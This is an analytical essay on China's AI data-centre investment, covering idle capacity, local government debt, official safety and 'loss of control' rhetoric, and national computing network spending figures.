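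Guo's breakdown by size is more useful. Centres with at least 10,000 chips generally fill more than 70% of their racks, but their servers are busy only 25–40% of the time. Among centres with about a thousand chips, the best reach 60–85% use, while most state-owned centres and those in western China reach 25–45% and lose money for years. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) also finds large differences in use, and singles out centres led by local governments or state companies. The national averages are uncertain, but these sources agree that local governments and state companies own much of the idle equipment, and the official warnings are aimed at the same owners.

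### What idle chips cost

Most of a computing centre's running costs stay the same whether or not customers come. Sheng's example, the western centre with about a thousand chips, costs more than 30 million yuan a year to run, according to *Science and Technology Daily*, an official newspaper. With 8,760 hours in a year, a thousand chips can supply 8.76 million chip-hours. At 30% use, customers use 2.63 million of those hours, and running costs are about 11.4 yuan for each hour used. At 90% use, they are about 3.8 yuan.

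| Share of chip-hours used | Chip-hours used in a year | Running cost per used chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.31 million | 22.8 yuan |
| 30% | 2.63 million | 11.4 yuan |
| 70% | 6.13 million | 4.9 yuan |
| 90% | 7.88 million | 3.8 yuan |

The calculation treats the 30 million yuan as fixed, but busy chips draw more electricity, so the gap in cost per used hour between a busy centre and a mostly idle one is somewhat smaller. The calculation also leaves out the cost of buying the chips. If, for illustration, each chip and its share of the server cost 100,000 yuan and lasted four years, that would add 25 million yuan a year and bring the full cost to about 21 yuan per used hour at 30% use and 7 yuan at 90%. Any purchase cost widens the gap in yuan.

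The real centre was probably worse off than the 30% row suggests. According to 心智观察所, less than half of the centre's racks held servers, and the under-30% figure covered only those installed servers. If the thousand chips were the planned size, customers were using less than 15% of it.

Rents have been falling at the same time. In *囤卡三年*, an account of companies that hoarded chips, Li Xiaonian (2026) reports that one provider's low-end computing nodes now rent for less than 6,000 yuan a month, down from 30,000. That is about 8 yuan an hour for a node, which often contains several chips. Even if each node had only one chip, that rent would not cover the running costs of a centre at 30% use. 科技四少 reports that small western operators lose money below about 70% use.

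Private companies made the same mistake, which supports the view that the problem is commercial. Hongbo, which prints lottery tickets, moved into AI computing in 2022, and its share price rose by almost 600% in 2023. In the first half of 2026 its computing revenue fell by 91%, and its computing subsidiary owed more than the subsidiary's assets were worth. Hongbo's shareholders bear its losses, whereas a public centre's losses add to the debts of the city and its financing vehicle.

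### Debt, falling prices and trade

Local governments are poorly placed to absorb such losses. In November 2024 the central government announced a 10 trillion yuan programme to swap local debts for cheaper official bonds. New loans to the same financing vehicles to fund computing centres that sit empty would partly undo that programme. Wright calculates that China's main public revenues (taxes, non-tax income and land sales) fell by almost 1.1 trillion yuan in 2025. The combined deficit of central and local government reached 9.0% of GDP, and Wright expects it to reach 9.5–10% in 2026 if revenue keeps falling.

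AI is a small part of this problem. The fall in revenue alone was larger than all estimated investment in AI and robotics hardware that year. In the first quarter of 2025, 128 intelligent computing projects had a planned total cost of more than 430 billion yuan, equal to about 1% of the special-purpose bonds outstanding in mid-2026. Even if Beijing cancelled all of them, it would still have a local debt crisis. The danger is more serious for some places. Dong'e, a county in Shandong province, once planned a computing centre costing 1.5 billion yuan. Chen reports that Shatian, a coastal town in Guangdong, announced a 100 billion yuan data and computing park in July 2026.

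Falling prices give the leadership another reason to dislike excess capacity. When factories can make more than customers want, they cut prices, profits shrink and debts become harder to repay. Wright says falling producer prices reduced tax revenue in 2025, when the economy grew by 4.0% in nominal terms, below the 4.9% assumed in the budget. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026) reports that 30% of industrial firms lost money in 2025 and cites a February 2026 review by the International Monetary Fund that put inflation at zero. The pressure had not eased by mid-2026. Industry used 73.0% of its capacity in the second quarter, one percentage point less than a year earlier, according to the National Bureau of Statistics' *Industrial Capacity Utilization Rate in the Second Quarter of 2026*.

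Deflation explains the general campaign against involution better than it explains a warning about AI. Building a computing centre supports prices at first, because the city buys steel, servers and power equipment. The glut comes later and mostly lowers the price of renting older chips, a small expense for most factories and households.

Trade friction is an even weaker motive. China had a record goods surplus of $1.2 trillion in 2025, and the IMF said Chinese exports were harming trading partners. Electric cars and solar panels add to that surplus, but empty data centres do not. Leaders may fear that AI will follow the same path as electric cars, though the debts are the more immediate problem.

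More broadly, IMF staff estimate that China spent about 4% of GDP on industrial subsidies in 2023 and that the resulting misallocation lowered GDP by as much as 2%. They recommended cutting industrial policy by about half and judged the campaign against involution insufficient. If they are right, Beijing has an economic reason to do considerably more to curb waste than it has done.

### Whether the public reasons are the real ones

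Officials do not always give their real reasons. A leader who feared AI might prefer to talk about debt, which provincial officials understand and which does not alarm the public or discourage engineers. Beijing appears to give some instructions on computing without announcing them. Che reports that many government-backed data centres received tacit orders to favour Chinese chips. Public statements are therefore an incomplete record of AI policy, and silence about safety in speeches to local investment officials is only weak evidence that safety does not worry Beijing.

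It is more revealing that officials want to put idle chips to work. In July 2026 the industry ministry promised to connect computing centres and make them easier for small companies to use, CCTV News reports. Raising average use from 30% to 60% would double the AI work that existing equipment does. A government that feared AI in general would have little reason to want this. The plan is weaker evidence against a narrower fear of the most advanced systems, because a leader could want every factory to use ordinary AI and still want limits on a few laboratories.

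If Beijing's warnings about waste were a disguised attempt to prevent dangerous models, they would be aimed at the wrong computing centres. The complaints fall mainly on local centres, many of which are too small to train a large general-purpose model from scratch. CAICT says such training requires a cluster of about 10,000 high-end chips, while small and medium-sized centres can adapt smaller models or run finished ones. Meanwhile, the industry ministry presents the 52 centres with more than 10,000 chips as an achievement.

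The warnings also cover industries that carry no risk of this kind. In July 2025, Xi named electric vehicles together with AI. 赛格大道 reports a count, by the research institute of the news outlet Yicai, of the industries that cities promote in their new five-year plans. China has 293 prefecture-level cities. AI appears in the plans of 119 cities and ranks fourteenth, while the "low-altitude economy" of drones and small aircraft appears in 257 and high-end equipment manufacturing in 217. Copying is therefore even more common in drones than in AI. Concern about waste explains the complaints about all these industries, while fear of AI would explain only the complaints about AI.

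Concern about waste therefore best explains the warnings to local governments, and is enough to explain them on its own. Beijing may also fear AI itself, and that fear could affect spending in other ways, such as through conditions on how companies train and release their models.

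## The case that fear of losing control of AI also restrains spending

Since April 2025 Xi has spoken about the dangers of AI more often and more specifically, and several analysts of Chinese policy think he means it. He has mostly raised them at study sessions, conferences and summits, not in the speeches where he complains about duplicated industries.

### What Xi and the regulators have said about control

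On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI, its first on the subject since October 2018. Xi told the other leaders that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges" as well as an unprecedented opportunity, according to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). He asked for new laws and for systems to monitor AI, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies. Less than three months later he asked whether every province needed to develop AI. The order of events gives some support to the view that safety concerns restrain spending, although at the April session Xi also asked for more computing power and for help from fiscal and tax policy.

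In September 2025 two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's most powerful internet and AI regulator, published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 as nonbinding guidance. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, a Carnegie Endowment analysis, report that a new appendix of principles puts loss of control first. Its drafters want a control system at critical stages so that "humans retain the final decision-making authority". For "extreme situations" they suggest circuit breakers and "one-click control", which amount to an emergency stop. They also warn that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

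None of the 62 chapters in the five-year plan of March 2026 has AI safety in its title (Sinocism, *China's 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*). The main passage on AI risk is in a section on regulation, where the government promises to manage risks over an AI system's whole life. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (aisafetychina, 2026) notes that the wording closely follows Xi's remarks of April 2025. The only specific dangers it found in the plan are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy.

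Xi was more explicit in July 2026, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In his speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), he asked countries to keep AI "always under human control" and to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert reactions to the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls this Xi's first known mention of loss of control in connection with AI specifically. Arcesati adds that Xi had warned about future technologies in general at the Politburo's January session. The official summary of that session, which CSIS translated, contains only a request to "guard against related risks".

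Xi then took the message to Donald Trump. At the White House in September 2026, he called for AI to stay "under human control", according to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). He repeated the call in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), gives the subject one sentence, between cooperation against crime and the question of Taiwan. In it, Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control".

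### Whether the concern is sincere

The Party has a selfish reason to worry because, as Sheehan and Singer point out, an AI system that escaped human control would also escape the Party's control. Its leaders insist on commanding the army, the press and the largest companies, so they could want a way to switch AI off even if they don't share Western fears of human extinction.

Sheehan and Singer also argue that the framework was meant mainly for readers in China. The CAC's bodies released it during a domestic cybersecurity week, although the United Nations General Assembly was meeting a week later. The standards committee also did follow-up work that would have been of little use if the aim were only to impress foreigners. In January 2025, four months after the first version of the framework, it released a draft list of the technical standards needed to carry the framework out. Ten days after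 the second version, it invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading AI risks.

The framework also had a foreign audience. The CAC published it in both Chinese and English, and its announcement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, refers to cross-border governance. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, told Chinese readers that the extreme risks were among the most important additions to the framework. In China Daily, which foreigners read, Hong described the measures as a sign of China's openness to cooperation. Sheehan and Singer think Beijing may be starting to give real weight to what had been mostly symbolic talk, but that it still puts development ahead of risk "in both rhetoric and practice".

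Two experts who attended the Shanghai conference came away with different impressions, which they describe in separate parts of *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026). Paul Triolo calls Xi's reference to safety "groundbreaking" and describes a growing network of Chinese institutes that test advanced models. Alvin Wang Graylin heard from contacts close to the regulators that "safety" in practice means security and control of information. He also found that the leading AI companies treat safety as a matter of following rules, and that loss of control is "largely absent" from their priorities.

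Triolo and Graylin can both be right, because Triolo was mainly describing Xi's speech and the testing institutes, while Graylin was describing regulators and companies. Graylin's evidence matters more for spending. Companies decide how large a model to train, and Triolo found little public evidence that the Shanghai AI Laboratory, perhaps the most capable of the testers, can demand access to a company's model before release.

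In the DigiChina collection, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group offers an explanation that has more to do with diplomacy. When Chinese models were far behind, officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem. Now that the models are close to the best, leaders who want a say in global rules have to show that they share international concerns. Lu leaves open whether the change is "strategic or opportunistic" and notes that China still imposes only modest requirements on the underlying models.

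The talks with Trump fit Lu's account. Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi could therefore ask for joint control of AI with little risk that the United States would hold him to a burdensome limit. His remarks to the Politburo are better evidence of what he believes, because he was addressing people who carry out his instructions. Xi is probably sincere about the danger, but he could still want China to build as much as it can afford.

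### Whether any of the texts sets a limit

None of these texts caps investment, the scale of training or computing capacity. The table pairs each text's main clause on control with its provisions on what to build or develop.

| Text | Clause on control | Clause on building or development | Cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politburo session, April 2025 | "ensure the safety, reliability, and controllability of AI" | "advance the construction of computing power infrastructure" | None |
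| Governance Framework 2.0, September 2025 | "humans retain the final decision-making authority" | Sheehan and Singer report none | They report none |
| Five-year plan, March 2026 | "full-lifecycle AI risk management system" | "accelerate the development of national computing hub clusters" | None in the chapters on computing and AI regulation |
| Xi in Shanghai, July 2026 | "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" | "seize this rare, historic opportunity" | None |
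| Trump–Xi talks, November 2026 | "ensure that AI always remains under human control" | None | None |

The nearest thing to a limit is the word "moderately" in the five-year plan. In Euclera's translation, the government will support suitable regions in "moderately expanding computing capacity" for uses that need a fast response. The plan attaches no figure to the word, and the passage is about meeting demand. In the same paragraph, the government promises more high-performance computing and lower costs for small firms. aisafetychina examined all 30 mentions of AI in the plan and reports no ceiling on spending or training.

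Most of the safety clauses call for monitoring, warning and emergency response, which do not require anyone to build less. An emergency stop could even make leaders more willing to approve a large model, because they would expect to be able to turn it off. Safety testing also uses computing power. Several Chinese developers told Graylin that companies short of chips are more likely to cut corners on safety, which is an argument for giving them more chips.

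### The two meanings of *anquan*

The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, so a translator's choice between them can change what a policy seems to be about. The five-year plan has the government strengthening what Euclera translates as "security monitoring" and aisafetychina translates as "safety monitoring". An English reader might take the first to mean protection against hackers and the second to mean watching for dangerous behaviour by an AI system, but the Chinese phrase could mean either.

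Triolo writes in the collection by Graylin and colleagues that *anquan* has more often referred to public safety and social stability in Chinese debates about AI. "Safe" computing may therefore mean a data centre secure against hackers or a reliable power supply. State media explained Xi's request for "safe" computing in Ulanqab in much the same way.

"Controllable" (*kekong*) is also ambiguous. Arcesati notes that it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology. Xi used it in two of these senses at the April 2025 session, asking for "autonomously controllable" hardware and software, meaning products that foreign governments cannot withhold, and later for the "controllability" of AI itself. The first request is a reason to spend heavily on Chinese chips.

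The term Xi used in July 2026, *shikong* (loss of control), is harder to dismiss. Yet Arcesati is not sure that he meant what Western safety researchers mean by it. An essay published in the Party's main theoretical journal the day before the speech treated human control more broadly, as including the preservation of people's judgement and power in a world full of AI. After the November talks, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) adds that the two countries are still competing for supremacy in AI. A military can keep humans involved in these decisions and still buy as much computing power as its budget allows.

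### Safety rules and budgets have different authors

The CAC and its standards committee write most of the safety guidance. The NDRC and the industry ministry plan computing capacity, and the finance ministry controls local borrowing. A CAC official who feared losing control of AI could not cancel a data centre in Gansu, but could make it harder for a company to release a model. The Governance Framework already grades AI systems by how intelligent they are, what people use them for and how widely people use them. Regulators could require stricter tests for the higher grades.

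Such rules can reduce spending without limiting budgets directly. Suppose a company spends 1 billion yuan on training a model that would earn 150 million yuan a month, after running costs, for ten months before a better one replaces it. The model would earn 1.5 billion yuan in all. If safety tests delay the release by two months and the replacement still arrives on the same date, the total falls to 1.2 billion. If they delay it by four months, the total falls to 900 million and the company loses 100 million. A company that expects a four-month delay might train a smaller model or none at all.

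Writing for DigiChina after Xi's July speech, Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China predicted rules of this kind, with more testing of models before release and stricter limits on what companies may publish. Graylin says developers find the existing rules burdensome. Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI governance who contributed to the same collection, points out that strong models such as DeepSeek-V3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 appeared under those rules. The burden has not kept Chinese companies from competing, though they might have trained more or larger models without it.

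The division of work explains why a finance official's notice on bonds would not mention runaway AI, but not why Xi never connects AI spending with that danger. At the April 2025 session he discussed fiscal support and unprecedented risks in one speech, to an audience with authority over every ministry. The five-year plan covers computing and AI regulation in the same part, two chapters apart. Both the speech and the plan were good places to present the danger as a reason to build less, but neither does.

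The economic ministries also pay attention to safety. In its March 2026 report to the legislature, the NDRC called for faster work on a framework to prevent and control AI safety risks, aisafetychina reports. That month the industry minister, Li Lecheng, said AI must "remain under the control of people". The planners know about the concern, so they could have called for less computing in their own documents if they thought safety required it.

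### The projects Beijing never ordered

Defenders of the safety reading can argue that a leadership worried about AI has less reason to fund an all-out race to build the most powerful system possible. This is a better reply than searching these texts for a hidden cap, because the leadership's caution would show in the projects it never orders. If the Politburo never approved a giant training centre, for example, no one would have to cancel it or publish a limit on it.

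The five-year plan offers some support for this. The government promises only "feasibility studies" for ultra-large AI computing clusters and speaks of "exploring pathways" towards general AI. aisafetychina finds the second phrase deliberately cautious, with no near-term timetable and no commitment to a single method, and concludes that Beijing is not betting only on making large models larger. Loke argues that China's strategy of openness implicitly rejects the idea of an arms race decided by a lead of a few months.

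In the same plan, the government promises "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in computer chips, machine tools and several other technologies, but it uses no such language about general AI. This contrast is probably the best textual evidence that safety concerns restrain spending, although better chips would also make larger AI models possible.

The "feasibility studies" are much weaker evidence. Euclera's translation uses the same term for a lunar research station and for the second phase of China's planetary exploration programme. Planners use the phrase for large, expensive projects whose engineering they have not settled, such as an ultra-large computing cluster, so it need not reflect a fear of losing control.

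Beijing could also have reasons other than fear of losing control not to order a race. China is short of the best chips. Practitioners told Graylin that Huawei's are about two generations behind the leading foreign ones, and that Chinese companies still train their most advanced models largely on Nvidia hardware they reach through partners abroad. A giant state cluster might have to use inferior chips. Leaders may also doubt that ever-larger models are worth the money, or prefer to spend it on putting AI into factories and hospitals. Graylin reports that Chinese laboratories describe artificial general intelligence as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. People who see it that way have less reason to race for it, even if they do not fear it.

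That makes the claim hard to test. Nobody can tell from the public record whether the Politburo rejected a project out of fear, rejected it as too expensive, or never received a proposal for it. A secret project would also leave no public order. If supporters count every missing project as a sign of caution, no amount of visible building can prove them wrong, because they can always imagine a larger programme that Beijing declined to fund.

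Future events could give better evidence of whether fear restrains spending. Minutes or a memoir might show that leaders turned down a specific training project because they feared losing control of the resulting model. The chip shortage may also ease. Triolo expects Huawei's Atlas 950 system, which links up to 8,192 AI chips, to give Chinese developers more capacity once it is fully available. If China had plenty of good chips and companies willing to pay for them, but Beijing refused to let anyone train the largest models, shortage and cost would not explain the refusal, and fear would be a much more likely reason.

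## The case that money is being redirected and not restrained

Beijing may want as much AI spending as before, or more, and object only to who spends the money and where. If so, its warnings push counties and indebted cities out of AI projects, while approved hubs, state operators and large companies build more than enough to make up the difference. Waste and fear of AI, by contrast, would both give Beijing reasons to want less spending overall.

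The NDRC's press conference of 31 July 2026 is good evidence for this view. The NDRC's spokesperson, Jiang Yi, said officials must not rush in together (*yihong ershang*) to build the national computing network, the same phrase the Party newspapers used. 证券时报's *4万亿元，算力网建设，迎来明确信号* (2026) reports that Jiang also said the network would bring 4 trillion yuan (about $590 billion) of new direct investment between 2026 and 2030. The NDRC would have little reason to advertise that sum if it wanted less computing overall.

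### The plans for a national network

AI Plus raised demand for computing. Eight months later, on 28 April 2026, the Politburo turned to supply, calling for faster planning and construction of six networks: water, power grids, computing, communications, urban pipelines and logistics. According to the official English account, Xinhua's *Xi chairs CPC leadership meeting on economic situation and work* (2026), it also promised to tackle involution-style competition and resolve local government debt risks. Bishop (2026), in *April Politburo meeting; Manus mess*, notes that the promise about involution was missing from the previous April's account and reads its addition as a sign of a tougher campaign. China can expand computing and reduce local debt only if somebody other than indebted local governments pays for the expansion.

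The six networks are also part of an effort to expand domestic demand and stabilise growth, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). In June the NDRC estimated that investment in the networks and related fields would exceed 7 trillion yuan in 2026 alone, the *People's Daily* (2026) reported. Total investment in China fell in the first seven months of 2026, while investment in information services and microchips rose sharply, according to *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), a review by BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute. With total investment falling, a large cut in data-centre building would have worked against the government's own growth policy.

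### What the 2 trillion and 4 trillion yuan figures cover

News reports also give a figure of 2 trillion yuan for the national network, half of what Jiang cited. It first appeared in January 2025, when Shen Zhulin, deputy head of the National Data Administration, said "data infrastructure" would attract about 400 billion yuan of direct investment a year for five years (Fan, 2025, *National data infra design underway*). The term covers much more than data centres. Shen was presenting the *Guidelines for National Data Infrastructure Construction*, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, in which three ministries plan to make most of China's public data, along with personal data and data that companies disclose, searchable in one catalogue by 2029. That requires identity checks and secure networks as well as computing power.

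In June 2026, Bloomberg's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026) reported the same sum again. Unnamed sources said the NDRC and other agencies were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years on data centres across the country, and to connect scattered facilities by 2028. China Mobile, China Telecom and other state firms would run most of the centres. The money would come mainly from central government bonds and state investment funds. With power grid work included, the total could reach at least 5 trillion yuan. The plan was still in early discussions, and the 2 trillion yuan excluded spending by private firms such as Alibaba and Tencent.

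Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) dismissed the story the next day because officials had announced the number 18 months earlier. Trivium is right about the number, but Shen was forecasting how much investment a broad data policy would attract, whereas Bloomberg's sources described data centres that the state would largely pay for. The sources may have confused the two, or planners may have reused an old total for a new purpose.

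The 4 trillion yuan figure for computing is more official because Jiang, a spokesperson, gave it in public, but it is not a budget either. 刘 (2026), in *“十五五”算力网建设将新增直接投资4万亿元*, reports planned investment of more than 5 trillion yuan for the power grid and about 5 trillion for urban pipelines, but for computing Jiang cited only a calculation by "relevant institutions". Xinhua's English report omits that attribution, so foreign readers could mistake a forecast for a commitment. Jiang also said computing relies mainly on investment by enterprises, a term that covers both state and private companies.

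| Sum | Who gave it | What it covers | Who would pay | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion yuan over five years | National Data Administration, January 2025 | Data networks, computing and data security | Investors that the policy attracts | Official projection |
| 2 trillion yuan over five years | Bloomberg's unnamed sources, June 2026 | A national network of data centres, without private firms' own spending | Mainly the central government and state funds | Draft under discussion |
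| 4 trillion yuan, 2026–2030 | NDRC spokesperson, July 2026 | The national computing network | Mainly enterprises, state and private | Estimate by unnamed institutions |

The state data centres in Bloomberg's account probably fall within the NDRC's 4 trillion yuan, so adding the two sums would count them twice. Subtracting Bloomberg's figure from the NDRC's would leave about 2 trillion yuan for everyone else, which is too little. *Examining China's AI Financing*, a September 2026 Rhodium Group report by Endeavour Tian and Logan Wright, projects that 13 large Chinese companies will spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026 and more than 1.2 trillion in 2027. If they then kept spending 1.2 trillion a year, their total for 2026 to 2030 would be about 5.7 trillion. The NDRC's estimate therefore either leaves out much of what companies spend or assumes that their spending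 will fall steeply after 2027.

The estimate is not a big increase on the previous five-year plan either. In 2022 an NDRC official expected investment in data centres and related fields to exceed 3 trillion yuan in 2021–2025 (Ouyang 2022, *China plans major hike in big data investment*). Four trillion would be a third more, if the two sums covered the same things. Companies' spending to date is better evidence than any of these forecasts.

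### Company spending after the warning

Rhodium projects that spending in 2026 will be 103% above the 2025 total, which works out at about 460 billion yuan. Spending grew by 33% in 2025, so the growth rate would roughly triple in the first full calendar year after Xi's question about every province. The credit rating agency Moody's expects a similar rise in capital expenditure, meaning spending on long-lived assets such as chips, servers and buildings. Caixin Global reports that Moody's puts the 2025 total for the country's biggest technology firms at about $65 billion and forecasts $140–165 billion a year for 2026 and 2027.

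Rhodium's list of 13 firms includes Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, the three state telecoms operators, two AI laboratories and four data-centre landlords. It omits ByteDance, the private company behind the Doubao chatbot. Yet Rhodium names ByteDance as the largest contributor to the 2026 increase, so the total probably covers more than the listed firms.

Company accounts confirm the rise. Alibaba spent 67.7 billion yuan in the quarter to June 2026, up 75% from a year earlier, according to TechNode's *Alibaba's AI spending lifts capex 75% as quarterly profit falls 76%* (2026). Tencent's spending rose 176% to 52.8 billion yuan, and Baidu's nearly tripled to 11.4 billion. ByteDance planned to spend $23 billion in 2026, according to Malik's *China's Tech Giants Race To Close AI Capex Gap With US Rivals* (2025). By the following June, Bloomberg reported that it might spend as much as $70 billion.

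Some of this money went to higher prices. Yicai reports that Alibaba attributes its spending increase partly to more expensive chip components. China's imports of integrated circuits rose 58% in value in the first seven months of 2026 but only about 8% in volume, according to BOFIT. Companies that doubled their spending may have bought much less than twice as much computing power.

Even so, China had 2.8 times as much AI computing capacity at the end of June 2026 as a year earlier, according to 金融界's *国家发改委：十五五算力网将新增直接投资4万亿* (2026). Operators therefore added about 1.4 million petaflops in almost exactly the year after Xi's question. At the July press conference, Jiang also announced that a cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made AI chips had gone into service, which suggests that the government does not fear ultra-large clusters.

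The capacity figures could miss a slowdown in new approvals after the warnings. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), which tracks more than 1,000 facilities, reports that Chinese builders routinely finish a 100-megawatt data centre in less than 12 months. Even at that speed, many centres that opened by June 2026 must have had land and money before Xi spoke. Beijing evidently let those projects finish, but it may have been approving fewer new ones.

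Alibaba's next results show that spending can slow for reasons unrelated to involution. *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026) reports that Alibaba spent 50.5 billion yuan in the September quarter, 60% more than a year earlier but a quarter less than in the previous three months. Chief executive Wu Yongming said Alibaba might lower its long-term computing targets and total investment plan, citing changes in computing policy around the world and new export controls that had made supplies uncertain. Alibaba also paid out 34.5 billion yuan more than it took in, counting investment. Wu still expects its heaviest spending in 2027 and the first half of 2028.

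### Where the building is going

Evidence that Beijing is redirecting money would have to show both that spending is growing and that money is leaving weak local governments. Central planners want the money to go to eight national hubs, ten clusters of data centres and three zones where officials plan computing and electricity together, according to the *People's Daily*.

In DigiChina's March 2026 forum on the five-year plan, Schaefer reads the plan's language on "orderly construction" as a sign that the central government is taking back control over where computing capacity goes. US export controls have made good chips scarce, and the state can do little to speed up chip engineering. But it can send work to underused data centres and stop scattered small ones from competing for the same chips.

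Scarcity makes redirection plausible. When chips are the bottleneck, a county that cancels its order frees those chips for another buyer, and the national total stays the same. If no other buyer wants them, the total falls by the size of the cancelled order.

Better scheduling could also supply more computing without new equipment. *织就算力一张网* (2026), a feature in a Guiyang newspaper, says most regions used to build for themselves, which left China with "computing islands". In the article, an executive at Sugon's Henan subsidiary says that sharing work between centres raised the network's utilisation from less than 50% to full load. Sugon makes computing equipment and has a commercial interest in the network's success, so the full-load claim needs caution.

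Inner Mongolia is the clearest example of a favoured region. Its computing capacity nearly quadrupled in under two years, to 363,000 petaflops in August 2026, according to Xinhua's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026). That equals about a sixth of China's AI computing capacity in June, although the regional figure may include some non-AI computing. One development zone in Ulanqab, the city where Xi gave his October warning, has 22 computing projects under construction and nearly 30,000 building workers. About 20 of China's 30 leading private computing companies have come to the region and together invested more than 200 billion yuan.

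Ulanqab's power use suggests that its new centres are in use. Its computing industry used 4.3 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025 and expects to use 9 billion in 2026. Electricity use is better evidence of activity than petaflops, which measure what chips could do, because an empty hall uses little electricity.

But Inner Mongolia's boom began before Xi asked his question, since counting back "under two years" from August 2026 puts its start in late 2024. Electricity there costs as little as 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour, which gave companies good reason to come without a push from Beijing. The boom shows where the leadership is happy to see data centres, but it is weaker evidence that companies built there because of the warnings.

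The evidence for a shift to state operators is mixed. Everlyn and colleagues report that state telecoms companies had most of the data-centre market in the 2010s and now own about a third of the country's capacity. ByteDance uses about a fifth of national capacity, nearly all of it rented. So far the shift has been towards private users, and the planned state-run network that Bloomberg reported would reverse that shift only if Beijing approves and pays for it.

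State money is reaching technology companies by other routes. Paul Triolo reports in the DigiChina forum that some major banks want to increase lending to innovative companies by about 30%. Caixin Global reported in a May 2026 cover story that the third phase of the national chip fund had been invited to invest in DeepSeek. Rhodium, however, expects state-led investment to stay focused on chips rather than on the laboratories that train the most advanced models.

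Cities outside the hubs are still spending. Jiujiang, in the inland province of Jiangxi, has invested more than half of its 2 billion yuan guidance fund, with priority for power and computing infrastructure. It also subsidises computing and electricity, according to 张 and 徐 (2026). Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, is in an approved hub and offers similar help. 廉 (2026) reports that the city budgets 128 million yuan a year for computing and AI, including 50 million for computing vouchers, and has set up a 3 billion yuan industry fund.

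Counties and towns are still pursuing projects too, though some of these fit the central plan. Chen reports that Jiashan, a county near Shanghai, has opened the first phase of a 5 billion yuan data centre, with 15,000 of a planned 30,000 petaflops. Jiashan belongs to one of the ten approved clusters, so its data centre fits the plan. Shatian, the coastal town with a 100 billion yuan project, is harder to reconcile with it, because Guangdong's approved cluster is in Shaoguan, in the north of the province. Chen was writing a year after Xi's question. If Jiujiang and Shatian are typical, money is reaching the approved hubs without leaving other places, and Beijing is neither restraining nor redirecting much of it.

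### The American comparison and the charge of underinvestment

American companies still spend far more. Moody's expects the six largest US cloud companies to spend more than $785 billion in 2026, about five or six times as much as their Chinese peers. Rhodium puts China's AI building at 15–20% of the American level. The difference in data-centre capacity is smaller. Caixin Global reports that the International Energy Agency counted 52 gigawatts in the United States and 28 in China at the end of 2025. Construction costs less in China, and capacity includes older centres for ordinary computing. Everlyn and colleagues put China's capacity at just over 24 gigawatts and warn that published estimates differ by a factor of 15.

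Comparing Chinese and American spending gives a rough check on whether Beijing's warnings slowed large companies, because Washington was not running a similar campaign against duplicated AI investment. After Xi's question, Goldman Sachs expected China's top internet firms to invest more than $70 billion in 2026, or 15–20% of what it expected from the largest American cloud companies. Bamboo Works' *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* dates the forecast to late 2025. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu spent 208 billion yuan, about $31 billion, in the first half of 2026, according to Rhodium. If they kept that pace and ByteDance spent only the $23 billion it first planned, the four would spend about $85 billion for the year.

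American companies also beat the forecast. Goldman's percentages imply US spending of roughly $350–470 billion, far below what Moody's now expects. China's share has still stayed at around 15–20%, although Goldman and Rhodium count different sets of firms. If the warnings had seriously held back China's large companies, that share would probably have fallen as American spending boomed. Easier access to chips in 2026 could have hidden a small effect, but a large one is unlikely.

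In July 2026 Caixin Global published an argument that China invests too little in AI. It begins with how AI differs from the older internet business. A social network can add a user at almost no cost, and each new user makes it more valuable to the others. An AI company pays for computing every time someone uses its model, its hardware ages quickly, and its customers can switch to a rival. Much of AI's benefit goes to the rest of the economy, so private companies invest less than would be best for society.

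On this argument, the American stock market has corrected the shortfall by accident. Excited investors pay for data centres that a careful calculation of profit would not justify, and AI investment accounted for nearly half of US economic growth in the first quarter of 2026. Investors in China have shown no comparable enthusiasm. Chinese AI start-ups raised more than 110 billion yuan ($16.2 billion) that quarter, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together raised about $172 billion, Bamboo Works reports. The Caixin argument is therefore that the Chinese state should step in with public finance and bank credit, even though some projects will duplicate others, because falling permanently behind in technology would be worse.

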